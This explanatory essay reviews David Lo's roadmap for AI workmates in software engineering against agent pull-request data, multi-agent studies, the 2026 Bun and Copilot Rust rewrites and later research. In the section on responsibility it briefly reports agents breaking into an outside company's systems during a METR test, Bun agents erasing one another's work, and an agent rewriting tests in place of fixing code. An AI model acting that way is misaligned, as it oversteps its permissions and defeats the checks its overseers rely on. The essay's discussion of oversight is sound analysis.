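"Flow" is the state of being so absorbed in a task that nothing else seems to matter. Lo wants researchers to find out when help from an AI tool supports flow and when it interrupts it (S2). He argues that a switch for turning the tool on and off isn't enough because people don't always know when they need help, and the productivity trial supports his argument.

Agents have changed when AI tools interrupt developers. A code completion tool interrupts them while they type, but an agent works alone for a while before returning a result. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found that GitHub Copilot's agent finished half of its jobs within 12.8 minutes, while the slowest 5% took more than an hour. These waits are long enough for a developer to start another task, which the agent's result may then interrupt.

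Lo also expects processes to change as agents take on more work, and he asks how teams get through the change (S3). He borrows a model from the family therapist Virginia Satir, in which a group moves from its old status quo through resistance and chaos to integration and a new status quo. Software teams went through a similar change when they adopted Extreme Programming, a method built on short cycles and close teamwork, and the benefits could take time to appear.

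If the same is true of AI, a short experiment may measure people during the chaotic stage and underestimate their eventual gains. The slowdown in the 2025 trial could be partly due to learning, since its developers had only moderate experience with AI. But the same explanation could be given for any disappointing tool. To distinguish slow adjustment from a tool that doesn't help, researchers would have to follow the same teams for months and state in advance how long they expect the dip to last.

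### From small tasks to whole changes

In 2023 most tools handled one small task at a time, such as summarizing code. Lo asks for tools that support the whole workflow (S4), beginning with ones that carry information and feedback from one task to the next. Coding agents have since taken on much more of the workflow, from reading a project's code to submitting a pull request.

Li and colleagues collected 456,535 pull requests that five agents had made on GitHub by 22 June 2025. To compare the agents with people, they took the 7,122 requests that went to projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and sampled 6,628 human pull requests from the same projects. The last column below, calculated from their results, excludes requests that nobody had yet accepted or rejected.

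| Author of the pull request | Accepted | Rejected | Median hours to acceptance | Accepted, among those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 | 82.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 | 75.4% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 | 61.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 | 70.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 | 50.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 | 54.3% |

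All five agents did worse than people on both measures, but the size of the gap depends on which measure is used. About 30% of Copilot's requests were still undecided, compared with 7% of people's. Among decided requests, Codex came within about seven percentage points of people. Undecided requests may fare worse than decided ones, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

The comparison is also not an experiment, because developers chose which jobs to give the agents. Li and colleagues identified agents' work by signs such as branch names, so they could have counted AI-written code without those signs as human-written. The data are old for such a fast-moving field, too, since collection ended five weeks after Codex came out.

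Results by type of task are closer to the map of strengths that Lo wants. For documentation, maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's requests, 85.7% of Claude Code's (out of about 14) and 76.5% of people's. Agents did worse than people on new features and bug fixes. These results suggest giving agents the documentation, which many of the Microsoft developers already wanted to hand over. But acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, and reviewers may be more lenient with documentation because a mistake in it rarely breaks a program.

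Checking AI's work is a large-scale problem here. One developer submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent's help, after submitting 176 in three years without one. Reviewers can't speed up that much. Copilot usually finished in under 20 minutes, but its accepted requests took a median of 17.2 hours from opening to acceptance, so nearly all of that time went on waiting and review. The median for Codex was 18 minutes, but Li and colleagues can't tell whether its changes were easy to judge or reviewers barely looked. Agents' requests were more likely than people's to get a recorded review, although 58.2% of agents' requests had none.

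### Talking to agents

Lo would like practitioners to talk to AI as naturally as they do to colleagues (S5). He imagines tools that understand diagrams, sketches, and gestures captured by a camera or wearable device. He also wants to fix conversations that keep repeating without solving the problem.

In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, He, Treude and Lo (2024) argue that natural language is often too ambiguous for instructing agents. People fill the gaps in one another's instructions from shared context and intuition, which language models lack. The researchers propose a prompting language designed mainly for models, in which a developer would state precisely each agent's goals and its interactions with others. The language would have to express complicated work and still be easy to learn.

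The two ideas could work together. A developer might speak freely to one agent, which would translate the request into the stricter language for the rest. Misunderstandings would then arise in the translation, so it matters that agents ask about unclear requests before acting on them. He and colleagues want benchmarks that test whether agents do this. They also suggest showing different people different views of an agent's work, since a project manager may need to know how a change affects the schedule, while a developer needs the details of the code.

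### Teams of agents

A multi-agent system gives several agents separate roles, often modeled on a human software team. Junda He and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of such systems, then asked one of them, ChatDev, to write two simple games. ChatDev's agents play a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. It produced a working version of Snake on the second attempt. Tetris took ten attempts, at about 70 seconds and two cents each, and the final version still did not remove completed rows, although the researchers had asked for that.

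The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that was already old by then, so the failure is weak evidence about what agents can do now. The researchers also did not give the same job to a single agent, so we cannot tell whether using a team helped. The failure is still informative because the system had its own reviewer and tester, and neither caught the missing requirement. All of the roles used the same model, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes.

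Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a change is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, so the two extra agents add nothing. In the pull request data, Copilot's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's changes. Li and colleagues warn that a reviewer from the same provider may overlook errors that an outside one would catch.

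Larger teams also have more to coordinate. Five agents form 10 pairs that might need to communicate, and 20 agents form 190. He and colleagues suggest putting some agents in charge of others, replacing full reports with summaries, and keeping shared facts in one place so that agents don't work from conflicting versions.

Lo wants agents to recognize one another's abilities and divide the work accordingly, both in fixed teams and among agents that have never met (S6). There has been less progress on the second case. Most of the systems that He and colleagues reviewed used fixed roles, and they knew of none that could reorganize itself as a project's needs changed. They also leave open how many people a team of agents needs, and suggest training models on past projects to predict the best ratio of people to agents. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (2026), a later review,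 still lists as future work a comparison between systems that involve a person and systems in which agents plan for one another or refine their own output.

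## What future did the paper predict, and how has it fared?

Teams that mix people and agents are part of a future that Lo calls Software Engineering 2.0 (SE 2.0). He says it could follow if researchers solve the problems of trust and synergy. SE 2.0 is a way of building any kind of software, but its name is easily confused with "Software 2.0", an existing term for software whose behavior comes from the learned weights of a neural network.

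### From tools to workmates

Lo distinguishes a "smart workmate" from a smart tool by its *responsible autonomy*, meaning that it works with little supervision and its colleagues can rely on it to do so responsibly. He compares the change to going from a smartwatch to a colleague like Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The tools of 2023 mostly served as assistants, but a workmate could also be a peer that develops part of a program, or a manager that plans and coordinates other people's work.

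Workmates would also have to cope with changing teams, fitting into projects already under way and adjusting when a person or another agent left.

Lo also thinks SE 2.0 needs new foundations outside computing. The law may have to settle who is responsible when a person and an agent build something together. Privacy and copyright rules would probably change too, and Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over both in 2022. His ethical concerns include job losses, and his economic concerns include the market for agents and their vendors' profits. He proposes no answers and leaves much of the work to other disciplines.

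### A timeline with two unknowns

The timeline grew out of the discussion at Lo's conference session in 2023. It has two milestones:

- "power" tools by Now + U years;
- workmates by Now + (*w* × U) years.

Power tools would work smoothly across a broad range of software tasks but still need close supervision. Lo gives no value for U, but he expects AI tools to improve much faster than smartwatches, which took nearly half a century to develop from the expensive, limited models of 1976. The multiplier *w* depends on how soon we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He notes that forecasts range from a few years to several decades.

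Suppose that "now" is 2023 and U is three, so power tools arrive in 2026. Workmates then arrive in 2029 if *w* is two, or in 2053 if *w* is ten. Both dates fit the timeline, as does any other date after power tools arrive. Even if we knew U exactly, we could not predict when workmates would arrive, because *w* can be any number above one.

Lo also expects each stage to arrive gradually, so no single event would show the forecast to be right or wrong. His definition of a workmate makes the forecast even harder to disprove, because agents that work alone but behave badly lack responsible autonomy, and their failure would only mean that SE 2.0 has not arrived yet. A testable forecast would specify a kind of task, the amount of supervision, an acceptable rate of serious errors and a year.

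Lo predicts that AI tools will first spread across many tasks under close supervision, and that people will then give them more autonomy because they have proved trustworthy. This prediction can be checked against events since 2023.

### A million lines in eleven days

The clearest example of what agents can now do under one engineer is the rewrite of Bun, a popular toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, which Rust's compiler can often catch before a program runs. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year.

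He first spent three hours with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled cleanly but freed a block of memory while another part of the program still needed it.

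None of the code worked after this first pass. Further workflows fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests. Bun's tests make about a million checks and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run against both the old and new versions.

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, but he could not have read everything they wrote. The change added about a million lines, so reading it all in that time would have meant roughly 150 lines a minute for ten hours a day. When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the workflow that had caused it instead of correcting the code by hand. Supervising the process in this way is looser than the close supervision that Lo expected power tools to need.

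Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, about six weeks after the translation began. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found support for this claim in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a newer version of Bun than any released publicly. The Claude Code release shows that Anthropic trusted the new code enough to ship it, but not how reliable the code is.

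GitHub took a slower route with the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company moved more than 800,000 lines to Rust in about 14.5 weeks, through 128 pull requests with human review, while still releasing new versions. If those pull requests held all the code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and it is hard to know how closely anyone read them. Stephen Toub, writing for GitHub in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

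Programmers used to treat such rewrites as a classic mistake. Joel Spolsky, a well-known writer on software, warned against them in 2000 after Netscape rewrote its browser, as Engineer's Codex (2026) recalls in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. The article lists recent rewrites at X, Shopify and Discord alongside the two above, and argues that AI has changed the economics. The list can't show how often rewrites succeed, because companies have little reason to announce the ones they abandon.

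Rewrites also suit agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and a good set of tests can detect many of the differences between them. Most software projects also require finding out what people want. Aleti and colleagues reserve the title "AI software engineer" for agents that can take part in the wider work, including requirements, design and maintenance, and can collaborate within human values and ethical limits. Bun's agents planned their steps and used tools, but Sumner had already decided what to build and how to organize the work.

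The order of events Lo predicted has held only in part. On well-tested code translation, agents have gone beyond what he called power tools. On other tasks they have not reached that stage, since only a fifth of developers who work with AI let it deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Autonomy has grown fastest where a computer can check the result, even though tools have not matured across the whole job.

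### Working alone and working responsibly

AI agents have a worse record on responsibility. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR investigated agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. The break-in required considerable autonomy, but such conduct would be unacceptable from a human colleague.

Smaller failures occur in ordinary work. Early in the Bun project, agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished changes. Sumner solved this by banning the commands and dividing the agents among four copies. The agents needed an explicit rule against discarding one another's work, which a human programmer normally wouldn't need.

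*Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports another case, from a workshop with 40 employees of a large company that makes embedded software, the kind that runs inside devices. One participant described an agent that had started changing the tests instead of fixing the code. The participant thought the team had noticed only because it still had sharp developers. This is a single anecdote, but any project that relies on tests has the same weak point, because passing them proves very little if an agent can rewrite them.

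"Responsible" can also mean answerable for the result, and in that sense nothing has replaced the human developer. Glaucia Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have enough control. A developer who must approve more than anyone can inspect may become what M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human, who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Melo wants agents to record what they did and why, and people to be able to interrupt and reverse the agents' actions.

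In Sumner's large rewrite, the reviewers and translators were all instances of Claude, so they might have shared blind spots even though the reviewers never saw the translators' reasoning. The tests were a more independent check because the Bun team had built them for the old version. If a flaw got past both the reviewers and the tests, a person would still have to answer for code that perhaps nobody had read.

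The employees in Kjellberg and colleagues' workshop did not seem eager to work with Lo's autonomous AI workmates. When asked what role they wanted AI to have in their teams, 70% chose developers who use agents over agents that replace developers. They expected engineers to spend more time checking results and applying their knowledge of the product. They also worried that faster coding would create an "illusion of productivity" if it led to more testing and review later. The workshop covered one company, whose products often need careful verification, so its employees may be more cautious than most.

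### Which version of software engineering is this?

In *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)*, Hassan, Oliva and colleagues (2024) describe a similar future, an era of AI teammates, but call it SE 3.0. They use SE 2.0 for the stage that Lo wanted to leave behind, in which a person drives the work and AI suggests code. Kjellberg and colleagues use another scheme, taken from an article co-written by Hassan and Jiang, who both also worked on the SE 3.0 paper.

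| Source | AI assists and people drive | Agents take on work themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Lo | Before SE 2.0 | SE 2.0 |
| Hassan and colleagues | SE 2.0 | SE 3.0 |
| Kjellberg and colleagues | SE 3.0 | SE 4.0 and SE 5.0 |

In the last scheme, the Bun rewrite fits SE 4.0, where a person chooses the task and the agent has some freedom in how to do it. In SE 5.0, agents drive development while people follow the progress and step in if needed.

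Lo asks how agents can join software teams and whether existing processes should change to suit them, while Hassan and colleagues want to reorganize the work around a person's intentions. A developer would explain what the software should do, the AI would ask questions and write the program, and the code would stay hidden unless somebody asked to see it. Teams would store and manage these conversations as carefully as they now manage code. People would read the code even less often to check it, so this approach depends heavily on other evidence that the program is right.

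Hassan and colleagues also ask whether an AI teammate that has learned one developer's habits over several years belongs to the developer or to the company when that person leaves. Lo's account of changing teams leaves this question open.

Their paper shows how quickly the field has moved. In 2024 the best autonomous agent they knew of solved 45.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real GitHub issues. They thought such agents had to overcome several challenges before real-world use, but less than two years later agents translated Bun.

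Neither Hassan and colleagues nor Aleti and colleagues cite Lo, although both describe AI as a member of the team. The idea therefore existed outside his paper, so its later popularity is not good evidence of his influence.

### How other researchers use the paper

Researchers who cite the paper tend to use it as a statement of problems. In *Augmenting software engineering with AI*, Ina Schieferdecker classifies research by purpose, the activity it supports, the type of AI and the degree of automation. Her literature search found 46 papers describing research roadmaps, and she summarizes eight, including Lo's. She presents trust and synergy as the obstacles to turning current tools into intelligent workmates, and says his proposals may lead to new studies that her taxonomy could classify.

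That taxonomy can record how much an AI system does alone, but not whether people trust it or work well with it. Schieferdecker treats human factors as a possible extension, so the taxonomy has no separate category for much of what Lo considered most important.

Melo's agenda, published in November 2026, is closer to Lo's, since it also moves from coding tools to trustworthy teammates. She cites his paper five times, always alongside other works and for broad points, such as the need for AI to support more of the development process. She doesn't adopt his timeline or the SE 2.0 label.

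Her own contribution includes two measures that Lo's roadmap lacked. The Contextual Alignment Score (CAS) shows how well a proposed change fits the project around it. Reviewers or automated checks score the change from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and the total is a weighted average:

CAS = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on criterion *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. In Melo's example, an agent repairs a failing refund but stores money as a decimal approximation, which breaks the project's rules. If the repair scores 1.0 for meeting the request, 0.2 for following conventions, 0.9 for respecting technical constraints and 0.7 for resembling past fixes, its CAS with equal weights is 0.7. A change that scored 0.7 on every criterion would get the same CAS, so Melo wants researchers to report the separate scores too.

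The other measure, Trust Calibration Time, is how long a developer takes to reach an informed decision about a suggestion. A shorter time isn't always better. Someone who accepts the faulty refund code in ten seconds has trusted it too much, while spending several minutes checking a risky assumption may be worthwhile. Melo proposes both measures but has not tested them.

She also describes most current assistants as reactive tools that respond to local prompts. That description fits code completion better than it fits the agents behind the 2026 rewrites. Her worries about oversight apply more strongly to those agents, because they produce much more for people to check.

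Lo treats greater autonomy as something tools earn by being trustworthy. Melo thinks researchers should focus on how people can inspect agents, interrupt them and hold them to account, rather than on making them autonomous. She doesn't direct this at Lo, but it challenges his assumption that a better workmate needs less supervision.

Lo has since worked on narrower parts of the vision. His 2024 review with He and Treude covers cooperation among agents, and *SecureVibeBench* tests the security of the code that agents write. Melo cites the review four times, mostly for specific points about how agents divide and coordinate their work.
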